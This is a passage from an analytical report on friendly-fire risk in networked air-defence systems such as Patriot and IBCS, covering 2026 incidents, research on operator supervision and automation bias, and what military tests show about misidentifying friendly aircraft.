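The same day, the Pentagon's spokesman announced that it would use "incorrect targeting" instead of "friendly fire". The new term is less neutral, because it suggests that somebody chose the wrong target. The Pentagon would presumably also use it when a missile is aimed at one object and homes in on another, as may have happened when Patriot interceptors shot down Lieutenant White's F/A-18 in 2003.

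The December F-16 case weakens the argument that separate national systems caused the Kuwait losses, because both aircraft were American and no border or secrecy rule between allies separated them. National divisions may still have contributed in Kuwait, but removing them would not end such mistakes. If the investigators publish more, the most useful details would be whether the two aircraft could see each other on Link 16 and whether IFF was working.

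Both cases are evidence about identification, because fighter pilots depend on many of the same things as a battery's crew, such as coded replies, shared tracks and labels that somebody else has applied. They should not count for or against automatic mode because, as far as anyone has reported, no Patriot or Aegis computer launched anything at these four jets.

They also show the danger of a crowded sky. This danger grows faster than the number of aircraft because each armed aircraft could mistake any of the others for an enemy. Ten in one area create 90 possible mistakes, and twenty create 380. Ground batteries and fighters sent up to chase drones add more.

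### A Patriot interceptor over Bahrain

The best-documented accident involving a ground-based interceptor happened in Bahrain. Before dawn on 9 March 2026, an explosion over the Mahazza neighbourhood injured 32 people and damaged about 60 homes. Central Command said an Iranian drone had hit the area and called reports of a failed Patriot a lie.

Lewis, Duitsman and Lair (2026), in *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, studied a video of a Patriot launch. The video shows a steep smoke trail from an earlier interceptor. A second interceptor flies much lower, tips downward and disappears behind a building at a height of about 240 metres, and a flash follows 1.3 seconds later. The researchers used landmarks and satellite images to trace the path from a battery about seven kilometres away to the damaged streets. They concluded, with moderate to high confidence, that the United States operated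 the battery.

The explosion's distance can be checked against the video's soundtrack, which runs for 19 seconds after the flash without any bang. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so the explosion must have been more than 6.5 kilometres from the camera. The damaged homes were about 7.4 kilometres away.

The damage was spread over several streets with no crater, and fragments had pierced a house 120 metres further along the interceptor's path. Lewis and colleagues thought this fitted the large warhead of a PAC-2 better than a drone, which usually explodes where it hits. They considered four explanations:

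- the crew fired two interceptors at one target, and the second malfunctioned
- the interceptor hit a real drone at low altitude, and the combined explosion damaged the homes
- the crew fired at a false radar return
- the interceptor missed, and the drone exploded over the homes by itself

They preferred the first. Three outside specialists found no reason to dispute the analysis, according to a Reuters investigation published in Dawn as *Patriot missile involved in Bahrain blast likely US-operated, analysis finds* (2026). Bahrain then admitted that a Patriot had been involved, but said it had hit a drone and had not malfunctioned. Neither government produced evidence of a drone.

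Which explanation is correct matters a great deal for assessing the risks of connection. A faulty motor or steering system would be an ordinary breakdown unrelated to shared data. A false radar return would be the same kind of error as the false tracks of 1991 and 2003. If the drone was real, the system may have identified it correctly, and the mistake was to fire a powerful interceptor so low over houses. The battery's records could probably identify the cause, but the public has only a video and photographs of the damage.

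Interceptions can hurt people even when identification and equipment both work. In June, debris from intercepted drones slightly injured an 11-year-old girl in Bahrain, according to Xinhua's *Child injured, houses damaged in Bahrain in intercepted Iranian attack* (2026). In November, Israel National News' *Interceptor missile falls in Bahrain* (2026) relayed a report that an interceptor had landed in a residential area. Hindustan Times' *Iran says targeted 2 US Patriot radar systems in Bahrain* (2026) reported that Bahrain spoke of damage from falling shrapnel and no casualties. Such harm should be counted as a consequence of air defence, but not as misidentification.

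### Estimating how often mistakes happen

The public record contains two events in which friendly forces apparently fired on American jets, one in Kuwait and one near Hormuz. The three F-15Es should count as one event because they were probably shot down because of the same mistake. To calculate a friendly-fire rate, a researcher would also need to know how many times an armed crew encountered a friendly aircraft and had to decide what it was, and nobody has published that number.

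The table gives the possible rates for three invented totals. It uses the standard 95% confidence interval for a count of two, about 0.24 to 7.2 expected events, and assumes that both events arose from the same constant risk.

| Encounters with friendly aircraft | Lowest plausible rate | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 41,000 | 1 in 1,400 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 410,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
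| 1 million | 1 in 4.1 million | 1 in 140,000 |

The true rate could lie almost anywhere between the extremes, which differ by a factor of about 3,000. Most of that range comes from not knowing the number of encounters, so publishing even a rough total would narrow it considerably. Central Command's activity figures are a poor substitute. By 3 March it had counted 200 fighters and 2,000 strikes, but those figures don't show how many batteries each flight passed, which might be none or a dozen.

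The count of two friendly-fire incidents may also be too low. The Congressional Research Service lists 81 American aircraft lost or damaged since the war began, and warns that the figure may change. At least 45 were MQ-9 drones, and it gives no breakdown of what destroyed them. A slow, uncrewed MQ-9 flying among Iranian drones would be easy to mistake for one of them, and a military that shoots down its own drone has no pilot to rescue or account for. If friendly forces shot down only two of the 45 in separate incidents, the count would double.

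A count of near misses would be even more useful, but nobody has published one for 2025 or 2026 like the reporter's count of false tracks in 2003. Two shootdowns could mean that systems rarely mislabelled friendly aircraft, which would be a reason to trust the labels more. They could also mean that systems mislabelled friendly aircraft every day and crews nearly always noticed. Safety would then have depended on crews having time to check, which they would lose in a heavier attack.

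## What operator research shows about supervising connected systems

Air-defence crews catch many of their computers' mistakes, and psychologists have spent decades studying when people catch such mistakes and when they miss them. Most of the research on Patriot operators comes from Hawley's team at the US Army Research Laboratory. In an email that Hawley quotes, Major General Vane, who asked the team to investigate the 2003 shootdowns, described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

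Hawley had warned the Army about this in 1992, in an early draft of *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005). A warrant officer on the Army's investigating team later told him that the draft had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in Iraq. That was generous, because by Hawley's own account, specialists can predict what kinds of mistakes operators will make but not when or how often.

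### From operator to supervisor

Sheridan, an engineer who developed the theory of supervisory control, ranked automation on a ten-step scale. At step one the person does everything, and at step ten the computer acts alone, regardless of human input. Patriot's semi-automatic mode corresponds to step five and its automatic mode to step six. Moving from five to six changes the operator's task more than a single step suggests, because the operator no longer decides on each shot and must instead notice, without a prompt, that the next one would be a mistake.

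Designers tend to automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people. Hawley and colleagues argue that the leftover tasks often don't make a coherent job. An operator who performs a few unrelated tasks has trouble forming a mental model, a working understanding of how the system turns a radar echo into a recommendation. Without one, the operator can't easily tell a strange but correct recommendation from a wrong one.

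Automation gives operators less to do but more to watch, because an automated system has more components and each has a status to check. Most of the time, nothing on the screen matters, and studies of vigilance found that even highly motivated people struggle to watch such a display for more than about half an hour. In 2003, about 60 Patriot fire units engaged nine missiles in 30 days, so a unit had on average one real engagement for every 200 days of operation. Some designers make operators keep a log to stay alert, but people can fill in a log without thinking about what they write.

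Someone who has only been watching an automated process takes longer to detect a problem and act on it than someone who has been controlling the process by hand. The person controlling it already has most of what psychologists call situation awareness, which means perceiving what is out there, understanding what it means and predicting what it will do next. A supervisor has to gain more of that awareness after something happens. Automatic controls can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until they no longer can.

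Skills fade as well. Airline pilots who rely heavily on automatic controls become worse at flying by hand, and the usual remedy is regular practice in a simulator. Simulators help less with the emergencies in which people matter most, because nobody can program an unknown fault. In the 1980s, the psychologist Bainbridge raised the harder problem that automated plants might be "riding on the skills" of people who had once done the work manually, and that later operators would never have those skills. A soldier who joins a Patriot unit today has probably never tracked and classified an aircraft without a computer.

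### Too much trust and too little

People who work with a reliable machine check it less. In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) report experiments by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman on imperfect decision aids. Operators looked less carefully at the underlying information when the aid proposed a decision. The aid's failures did more harm when it was more reliable.

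A more accurate computer can still make the whole system safer when its crew becomes less alert, but by less than the computer itself improved. Suppose a computer mislabels one friendly aircraft in 1,000 and an alert crew catches 90% of the errors. One aircraft in 10,000 is then in danger. If engineers cut the error rate to one in 10,000, but the crew relaxes so much that it catches only half of the errors, one aircraft in 20,000 is in danger, so a tenfold improvement in the computer only halves the risk.

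Operators can also trust a machine too little. Frequent failures make people doubt it, and their trust recovers slowly, usually after they have learned its pattern of faults. Work by Wickens, Dixon and Ambinder, which Hawley and colleagues also cite, suggests that people can cope with an imperfect aid if someone has warned them where its errors come from. An aid that was right less than about 75% of the time was worse than none. Hawley adds that operators who refuse to let the computer act could be overwhelmed in a large missile attack.

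Some of what looks like over-trust may be a reasonable response to the stakes. In a student project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Bertuccelli (2004), in *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, asked why crews kept using automatic mode when the radar had known problems. One possible reason was the difference in cost. A missed missile might kill thousands of people, and a wrong shot fewer than ten. If an interceptor always works and a crew wants as few deaths as possible, it should fire whenever the chance that the missile is real exceeds

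F / (F + M),

where F is the number of deaths from a wrong shot and M the number from a missed missile. With F at 10 and M at 1,000, the threshold is about 1%, and a crew that fired at very doubtful tracks would be acting sensibly. For a missile falling on open desert, a missed shot might cost one life on average and a wrong shot two. The threshold is then 67%. Bertuccelli notes that crews had heard warnings of nuclear, biological or chemical attack, which would have pushed them towards the low threshold.

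Hawley places Patriot in what other researchers had called the "dangerous middle ground" of automation. The computer does too much for its operators to stay practised and alert, but it is not reliable enough to run without them. Pentagon policy has long required "positive human control" of such systems. In Hawley's experience, officials treat the requirement as met when somebody is sitting at the console, but a system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

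### What connection adds

In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley describes how, over 25 years, the chain of people and equipment behind each Patriot shot grew to include parts outside the unit, and managing an air battle became more complex. IBCS, developed later, takes this further. Few researchers have measured the extra work, so what follows about it is mostly inference from how the systems operate.

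A connected crew has more status displays to watch, and many of the faults they show are in distant equipment that the crew can't inspect or repair. If each of five linked units has a fault 5% of the time, independently of the others, then at least one has a fault 23% of the time (1 − 0.95^5). Faults somewhere in the network are then common, and crews learn to carry on despite them. The few faults that could cause an aircraft to be misidentified may look much like the rest. Even on a single ship, the Gettysburg, watchstanders did not know that their IFF was failing.

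*Communication Interrupt Effects on Tactical Decisions* describes how crews in naval exercises responded to information that was late, contradictory or partly wrong. They often put off decisions, ignored other sources that could have helped, and acted on a mistaken picture of the situation. These observations were made without a controlled comparison, and the paper calls for experiments to measure each effect.

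Supervising officers also have to keep track of the settings on other crews' equipment. A battalion officer who directs four batteries, each with two firing modes and launchers that may be ready or on standby, faces 4^4, or 256, possible combinations. Most of them never matter, but in 2003 one of them meant that an order to prepare had the effect of an order to fire. A display can show the settings, but an officer under pressure still has to look at the display and remember what each combination does.

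Hawley and colleagues point out that members of an automated crew interact less, so their ability to coordinate may have decayed by the time they need it. But connecting systems means crews need to coordinate more, and with people they don't know. Two crews who rarely speak to each other may have to settle within seconds which track they mean, whose data are better and who has the authority to shoot.

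Connecting systems can also reduce a crew's work. Software that merges the reports of five radars saves the crew from comparing them by eye, and an aircraft that broadcasts its own position leaves them less to work out. But merging may hide a disagreement between radars that would have made someone suspicious. The psychologist Klein, whom Hawley and colleagues cite, argues that such filtering keeps experts from finding the clues they need and beginners from learning what the clues are.

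### Forty seconds to stop a launch

The times in this illustrative example are invented. A computer has wrongly classified a friendly aircraft as a ballistic missile, and in automatic mode it will launch an interceptor in 40 seconds. The crew can judge the track from their own data alone, or they can also call another unit and wait for its answer before acting. In the last column, the two units have the same object under different track numbers.

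| Step | Own data only (seconds) | With a call | With a call and different track numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the track may be wrong | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Check its speed, height and IFF | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Reach the other unit | – | 6 | 6 |
| Agree which track they mean | – | 3 | 10 |
| Wait while the other crew looks and answers | – | 8 | 8 |
| Decide and stop the launch | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | **19** | **36** | **43** |

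The call fits into 40 seconds if the track numbers match, but a crew whose average time is within that limit can still often be late. If the total time has a standard deviation of eight seconds, a crew that averages 36 seconds will be late 31% of the time.

Whether the call is worthwhile depends on how much it adds to the crew's own data. Suppose those data reveal half of all such errors, and the other unit's view raises that to 90%. An alert crew that calls would stop about 62% of the wrong launches (90% of the 69% of cases in which the answer comes in time), while a crew that relies on its own data would stop 50%. If the track numbers are mismatched, the crew that calls would stop 32%.

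If the crew is at the end of a dull shift and takes 20 seconds to notice the problem instead of eight, they would stop about 43% of the wrong launches using their own data, but only 14% if they waited for the call. The second opinion therefore helps only when the crew is already paying attention. A crew could also stop the launch first and ask afterwards, which protects the aircraft but gives a real missile more time to get through.

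Real timings are hard to find. Bertuccelli's rough estimates for Patriot were 20 seconds to detect a launch, 10 to 60 seconds for the crew to verify and identify the object, and 20 seconds to choose a launcher and load its data. The total is 50 to 100 seconds, and all of the variation comes from the crew's step. For comparison, Bertuccelli puts the flight time of Iraq's Al Samoud missile at three to four minutes.

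### Experiments with trained operators

The experiments closest to real air-defence work put Patriot officers in the Army's simulators at Fort Bliss, Texas. In *Examining the effect of information sequence on Patriot air defense officers' judgments*, Adelman and Bresnick (1992) tested whether the order of information affects officers' conclusions. Logically, the order should make no difference. Suppose an aircraft is as likely to be hostile as friendly. It leaves a safe corridor, which hostile aircraft do four times as often as friendly ones, and then does something that friendly aircraft do twice as often as hostile ones. The odds that it is hostile are 4 × ½, or two to one, whichever event comes first.

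Adelman and Bresnick (1995) report in *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence* that, under certain conditions, officers who received the same information in a different order made different identifications and took different engagement actions. Adelman adds in *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing* that the effect occurred both in officers working alone and in teams of two, so adding a second person did not remove it. Officers gave the most weight to the latest information unless they could explain it away, in which case they kept their first impression.

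This finding is more troubling for a connected system, although the experiments used Patriot alone. Information from other units arrives in an order that depends on radio delays and on which unit saw the aircraft first. If a "hostile" label arrives over the network before the crew has looked for itself, the crew may explain away later signs that the aircraft is friendly. An experimenter could test this by varying which unit reports first.

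The Army Research Laboratory has also studied how to present information to THAAD operators, including how to categorise it, where to direct their attention and which items are critical. The studies were meant to help design one system's screens. They don't show what happens when the same operator must also keep track of a Patriot battery and a ship.

Professionals in other fields make related mistakes. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that giving radiologists an AI system's predictions didn't improve their performance on average, but giving them background information that the AI lacked did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. A crew would make the second error if it took two reports of one radar's track as two separate sightings.

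Experience does not reliably protect operators from automation bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues in which experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. An omission error is a failure to act because the machine gave no alert, as when a supervisor does not notice a bad track.

### Experiments with the public and with cadets

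The largest experiment on identifying aircraft with AI advice, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), recruited 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they identified ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, described as coming from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

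How often people changed their answers after AI advice depended on their knowledge and experience of AI. The predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little are the most overconfident. The differences are modest, and the fall at the upper end depends on a small part of the sample, since about three-quarters of participants scored below roughly 0.31 on an index that runs from 0 to 1. The switching rate also includes changes from wrong answers to right ones, so a high rate is not by itself a sign of bias.

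People who did well in practice were less likely to change their answers after AI advice. Those who got every practice aircraft right changed them about 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. This is sensible, and it suggests that skill at the task itself protects people from bad advice.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When the AI's advice was wrong and the aircraft was visible enough to check, cadets followed the advice at a predicted rate of 8.3% (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%), compared with 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%) for the survey group. These rates come from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice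 scores and attitudes to AI.

Cadets also responded to how the researchers described the adviser. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told it had "undergone extensive testing" and in 4.6% when told it was still being tested. The public's rates were almost identical, at 11.7% and 11.4%. The adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other, because the researchers had made all the advice right or wrong at random. Adjusting trust to fit a description helps only if the description is true. Even a well-trained crew can't adjust for a software fault that nobody has told it about.

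Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets were as reluctant as the public to accept correct advice, which both groups rejected in about 45% of trials. That comparison looks unreliable. With 702 people, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should have been about 1,560 easy rounds with AI advice. Kahn and colleagues count 1,592, which is close to that total, so they seem to have included rounds in which the advice agreed with the participant's first answer. Someone who was right from the start and kept that answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

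The result for wrong advice is more reliable. During practice, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, barely better than guessing. Wrong advice therefore contradicted more of the cadets' answers and had more chances to mislead them, yet they followed it less often than the public did.

The study can't establish that military training caused the difference. The cadets were all at one American academy and took the test in 2025, while the public sample came from nine countries in 2022. The academy also selects its cadets, and they knew more about AI than the public sample did. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the cause.

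Neither experiment tested vigilance. Every round presented an aircraft and a question, and the advice was wrong half the time, so participants had good reason to stay suspicious. A Patriot operator may see thousands of correct labels before a wrong one, with no signal that a check is needed. The results are useful evidence about how people judge advice they are already examining, but they provide little evidence about whether a supervisor would have started to examine it.

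### Can training make supervision reliable?

CSET is optimistic that organisations can reduce automation bias through training, design and better procedures. The cadets' results are consistent with this view, and there is plenty of room for improvement. In 2006, Hawley and colleagues compared how long people prepared before working unsupervised on Patriot and in similar jobs.

| Job | Time to qualify |
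|---|---|
| US Patriot officer | About 8 months |
| US Patriot enlisted operator | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot officer | At least 31 months |
| US air traffic controller (en route) | 28 to 40 months |

More than half of the American enlisted operators' initial course covered maintenance. Hawley and colleagues cite research on expertise that puts the minimum for any complex job at about 5,000 hours of practice, or two years of full-time work. Eight months is a third of that, though the figure is a general rule. The comparison shows that other organisations train for much longer, but it doesn't include error rates, so it doesn't show how many mistakes the extra training prevents.

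What crews practise matters as much as how long they practise. Hawley and colleagues wanted crews to face confusing scenarios with surprises instead of rote drills, and to get detailed feedback from an expert afterwards. They also wanted whole crews to train together, which the US Navy had concluded was necessary after more than ten years of research following the Vincennes shootdown. After a scenario has been used about three times, trainees recognise it and start to play it like a game, so its faults no longer surprise them.

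The Army tried part of this. According to Armed Forces Journal, Hawley's team and the Air Defense School ran a demonstration course for soldiers from an operational Patriot unit, with good results. Units could then buy the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered most important. The Army also added a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent to each engagement, but crews then needed training in the new procedures. Routine transfers kept moving soldiers out of their jobs before they became experts.

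By 2017, Hawley had become more pessimistic. The Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong and was teaching crews to question its labels, but it had not made their training much longer overall. Hawley was "no longer sure" what adequate training meant for someone who supervises a nearly autonomous weapon, and he called reliable supervision an unreasonable expectation in many respects. Eleven years earlier, he and his colleagues had already written that even well-prepared operators might not manage to trust the computer in exactly the right situations.

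The two views are easier to reconcile if the steps in the 40-second example are considered separately. Training can plausibly make a crew faster and better at checking a track, calling another unit and deciding. Research that Hawley and colleagues cite also indicates that experts recover their awareness more quickly after an interruption. The weak point is the first step, noticing that something needs checking, because the limits on attention affect motivated and experienced people too. Hawley's doubt is best supported for this step. It would be a mistake to extend it to everything a crew does, or to assume that a crew who perform well in a busy exercise would notice one bad label in a quiet month.

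None of these experiments tested a crew supervising several linked air-defence systems. The Patriot studies involved one system, and the cadets and the public each had one adviser at a time. Other recent work has a similar scope. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026), for example, examines an imperfect aid for avoiding drone collisions. The claim that connecting systems overloads operators therefore rests on good evidence about supervising one machine and on inference about the effect of adding more. The experiments give no better support to the opposite claim, that a shared picture makes the job easier.

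A direct test would give similar crews the same attack, with and without links to other systems, and count the dangerous faults they missed. To detect a rise in missed faults from 10% to 20%, researchers would need about 200 observations in each condition, at the usual standards of 5% significance and 80% power. They couldn't get these by showing each crew dozens of faults, because a crew that meets a fault every few minutes starts looking for the next one. With one fault per crew, the experiment would need about 400 crews, which would be hard for an army with 15 active Patriot battalions to provide.

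## What military tests have and have not shown

Armed forces regularly test linked air-defence systems with real crews and sometimes with live missiles. Testers mostly check whether a new connection works, for example whether one system can fire using another's radar data, and they usually find that it does. The tests provide much less evidence about how often a connected defence would mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile. Measuring that would take far more trials, with many friendly aircraft in the sky.

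### Four kinds of test

In a live intercept test, a crew fires a real interceptor at a target missile or drone over a test range. Every step from detection to collision has to work, so the test can reveal faults that nobody thought to simulate. These tests are rare because they are expensive. According to DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, the Missile Defense Agency often designs them to demonstrate one new capability, which makes them less realistic.

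A ground test connects the systems' real computers and software to simulated missiles, an arrangement called hardware-in-the-loop. Testers can simulate a large attack, repeat it with changes and see whether one missile appears as two tracks. No interceptor flies, so the results depend on how well the simulation reproduces missiles, radar echoes and debris.

Computer models can also replace the equipment, which lets analysts simulate many engagements. Somebody then has to show that the models match reality. Verification checks that the code does what its designers intended, and validation compares the model's predictions with real events. Accreditation is an official decision that the model is good enough for a particular use.

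Cyber tests usually have two stages. Testers first work with the people who run the system to look for weaknesses, then act as attackers and try to disrupt a mission.

DOT&E lists 22 missile-defence tests and demonstrations in fiscal 2025, but crews fired interceptors at real targets in only three. Aegis, on ships or on land, fired in two of these and Patriot fired in the third, so no two of the three main American systems fired together in any live test on the list.

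### Five targets at once

The three systems fired together in October 2012, at Kwajalein Atoll in the Marshall Islands. DOT&E's *Ballistic Missile Defense System (BMDS)* calls this the most complex missile-defence flight test the Pentagon had attempted. Satellites gave early warning, a forward-based radar sent cues through C2BMC, and crews faced three ballistic missiles and two cruise missiles almost simultaneously.

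| Target | System that fired | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Medium-range ballistic missile | THAAD | Destroyed |
| Short-range ballistic missile | Patriot | Destroyed |
| Cruise missile | Patriot | Destroyed |
| Cruise missile | Aegis | Destroyed |
| Short-range ballistic missile | Aegis | Missed |

Patriot's part of the test went well despite difficult conditions. DOT&E's *Patriot* reports that the battery fired through debris from THAAD's interception and that its crew cleared a radar fault in time.

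The Aegis miss could have tested layered defence, but the Missile Defense Agency had not designed the test for Patriot to engage missiles that Aegis or THAAD missed. The test office had recommended a similar trial with THAAD in its 2005 entry on Patriot, *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)*. The 2012 test therefore showed that three systems could fight side by side, but not that one could take over when another failed to intercept its target.

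The test also showed little about identification, since all five targets were hostile. Afterwards, DOT&E recommended that the Army test Patriot in exercises with "large numbers of different aircraft types", as it had in almost the same words eight years earlier. It also asked for targets that appear without notice during a long period.

Ground tests from the same period revealed faults in command and control and in how the systems exchanged data. These faults affected track processing and crews' understanding of the situation, and would not have shown up in a count of destroyed targets.

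### Joining THAAD and Patriot

The Army and the Missile Defense Agency have linked THAAD and Patriot in two ways. In one, a Patriot battery launches its own interceptors using THAAD's track. In the other, THAAD itself controls Patriot's PAC-3 MSE interceptors.

Patriot took three attempts to hit a target using THAAD data. In October 2019, the target flew off course and safety officers destroyed it before THAAD's radar had found it. In February 2020, THAAD tracked the target and passed the data to Patriot, which fired two interceptors. Both missed because their seekers never began searching for the target. DOT&E's *PAC-3* traces the failure to an error in a new process for updating the interceptors' software. Laboratory runs before the flight had not revealed the error because they used a different update process. The Army corrected the process, and Patriot hit its target in October 2020.

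According to DOT&E's *THAAD*, the Army decided that the February miss was unrelated to the link between the systems. That seems right, since the data had arrived and Patriot had launched on it. But the miss also shows the risk of relying on ground tests, because the laboratory had tested software that reached the missile by one route, while the missiles on the launcher had received theirs by another. Even a simulation of thousands of engagements would have left out this difference.

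The second kind of link worked in both of its first tests. In February 2022, THAAD launched and guided a PAC-3 MSE against a simulated missile, and in March it used two of them to intercept a real target. DOT&E notes that testers left THAAD without interceptors of its own in March to make sure it would use Patriot's. This was a sensible way to prove the function, but it meant the crew did not have to decide, as they would in war, which interceptor to use and which to save for the next missile. DOT&E had asked in 2020 for operational flight tests of engagement coordination with the full network. After the 2022 tests, it still wanted more testing of the two systems together.

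### A perfect score for IBCS

Northrop Grumman, the main contractor for IBCS, says in a release that the system has succeeded in all 32 of its flight tests since 2015 (ASDNews, *Integrated Battle Command System Proves Performance in Flight Test*). No public report contradicts the company's own count.

On 2 October 2025, soldiers used IBCS to destroy two manoeuvring cruise missiles over White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Pierce reports that the first interceptor fired at each missile hit it. Northrop Grumman's *Integrated Battle Command System Intercepts Cruise Missiles in Key Test* (2025) adds that Navy participants were connected to the network. The test is good evidence that IBCS can track two difficult targets, choose weapons and guide an engagement to the end.

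The crew may have been better prepared than most, though. DOT&E's *Integrated Fires Test Campaign (IFTC)* describes their unit, 3rd Battalion, 43rd Air Defense Artillery, as the programme's former designated test battalion. A 2012 Patriot user test had the opposite problem, because the Army had moved many experienced operators to deploying units beforehand. DOT&E has asked for test units with the same mix of skill as the rest of the force.

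A test record also depends on how "success" is defined. Defense Daily's *Patriot MSE Missile Misfired During Most Recent IBCS Flight Test* describes a test in which one interceptor misfired and IBCS used another to destroy a ballistic missile. IBCS can have a perfect record only if this test is counted as a success or left out. Counting it is reasonable, because IBCS did its job and may have shown the value of having several launchers on one network. But the record then reflects only whether the target was destroyed and omits problems such as the misfire.

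### What the user test of 2016 found

The difference between hitting a target and working reliably was much larger in spring 2016, when soldiers first used the whole IBCS in field conditions. The trial included three 72-hour periods of continuous operation and two missile flight tests. Defense Daily's *U.S. Army Conducts Flight Test of Missile Defense Command System* reports a successful double interception on 8 April, apparently in one of those flight tests. Both tests are presumably part of Northrop Grumman's unbroken run.

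DOT&E's *AIAMD* describes problems during the rest of the trial. For most of the continuous operation, the screens showed several false tracks when only one test aircraft was flying. IBCS also produced duplicate tracks on Link 16 and had trouble determining which unit should report an object. Soldiers could not coordinate effectively with those authorised to identify and engage aircraft. When a relay failed, the crew lost the use of the radar or launcher connected through it.

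Workstations froze, and the median repair took about 13 minutes, longer than the nine minutes the missile coasts towards its target in the earlier three-system example. The whole system had a 6% chance of running for 72 hours without a failure that stopped it, against a requirement of 90%. If such failures come at a constant rate, 6% corresponds to an average of one every 26 hours, and 90% to one every 683 hours.

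Jassey, an official on the programme, told Breaking Defense (2017) that the improvements since the trial were "enormous". The Army's actions give this some support. It postponed its production decision until the contractor had dealt with the software faults, ran another user test in 2020 and later approved full production. However, DOT&E put its main findings on IBCS in a classified report in March 2023, so outsiders cannot tell how often the improved system still produces false tracks. In its next two annual reports, DOT&E asked the Army to finish correcting the faults described in the classified report and to demonstrate the corrections.

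DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes a further operational test, which began late, in June 2025, because the simulation of enemy threats was not ready. The Army's testers accredited the simulation before they began, but some faults remained, and they planned to repeat the simulated part of the test in early 2026. Pierce calls the October flight the "culmination" of the test, but the simulated part, which could present crews with large attacks, was still incomplete. The Army intended to use the test results to decide whether to send IBCS to Europe and the Indo-Pacific. DOT&E said it would classify these results too.

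Militaries have good reasons to keep a weapon's weaknesses secret, and secrecy is not a sign that the test results were bad. But because of it, the public sees the flight tests, which the manufacturer advertises, and very little of the longer trials, in which crews are more likely to encounter false tracks.

### How much 32 successes can prove

Suppose that every flight test has the same chance of failure, *p*, and that the tests are independent. The chance of 32 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^32. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with this record at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

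(1 − *p*)^32 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/32) ≈ 0.089.

A system that failed in about 9% of such tests would still have a one-in-20 chance of a perfect record. The 9% is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. Ruling out lower failure rates takes many more tests, as the table shows. The table's last column assumes three tests a year, roughly the pace since 2015.

| Failure rate to exclude | Tests needed without a failure | Time needed |
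|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 10 years |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 100 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,000 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | 100,000 years |

The calculation includes early tests, which provide little evidence about the current version of IBCS because engineers changed its software and hardware several times during those ten years. If only the last ten tests are relevant, the upper limit rises to 26%. Combat may also be harder than the tests, in which case the limit does not apply to it.

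### Why interceptions say little about friendly aircraft

Even 300,000 successful interceptions would not show that a system can recognise friendly aircraft if every target was a missile, because a computer that labelled every object a missile would also pass. Missing a real threat and attacking a friendly aircraft are separate errors, and a change that makes one less likely can make the other more likely. The criteria that contributed to the Tornado's loss in 2003, for example, were broad so that they would cover many kinds of anti-radiation missile.

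To measure the second error, testers need to count encounters with friendly aircraft. By the same arithmetic as before, they would need about 300,000 encounters without a mistake to rule out an error rate of one in 100,000. In the earlier calculation for the 2003 war, that rate gave a 34% chance of a shootdown even if each flight passed only one battery.

Real tests fall far short of this number. The Army's 2023 test campaign for IBCS and a new radar included four days of tracking live aircraft, without jamming or other interference. If, hypothetically, 20 friendly aircraft had each provided ten separate encounters a day, the total would have been 800. The system could have handled all of them correctly and still have a true error rate of 0.37%, or one in 270. At that rate, about 150 aircraft would be wrongly identified as targets over 41,000 flights, the number flown in 2003. DOT&E notes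 that the Army does not have enough fixed-wing aircraft for such tests and needs help from the Air Force and Navy.

The encounters would also have to vary. If one aircraft with a working transponder flies past the same radar ten times, testers learn little about aircraft with broken transponders. Misidentification often requires an unusual combination of conditions, such as a failed IFF reply, a neighbouring radar on the wrong frequency and a crew that expects an attack. A crew on a test range expects a target and is nearly always right, whereas nearly everything in the sky over Iraq in 2003 was friendly.

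Testers could collect far more encounters by using a network to track ordinary air traffic for months with its launchers disconnected, then comparing its labels with the aircraft's known identities. The 2016 trial shows that tracking without shooting can expose false tracks. Testing on ordinary traffic would still leave out many causes of confusion in war, including damaged transponders, evasive flying and enemy jamming.

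### The missing models

Simulation is the obvious way to test with more targets and in more dangerous situations. In 2005, the test office called for Patriot simulators that could test a whole battalion under load with realistic numbers of targets, "including friendly aircraft", to reduce the chance of missing problems.

Twenty years later, DOT&E's list of the five main challenges for American missile defence was largely about testing. It was unchanged from the year before:

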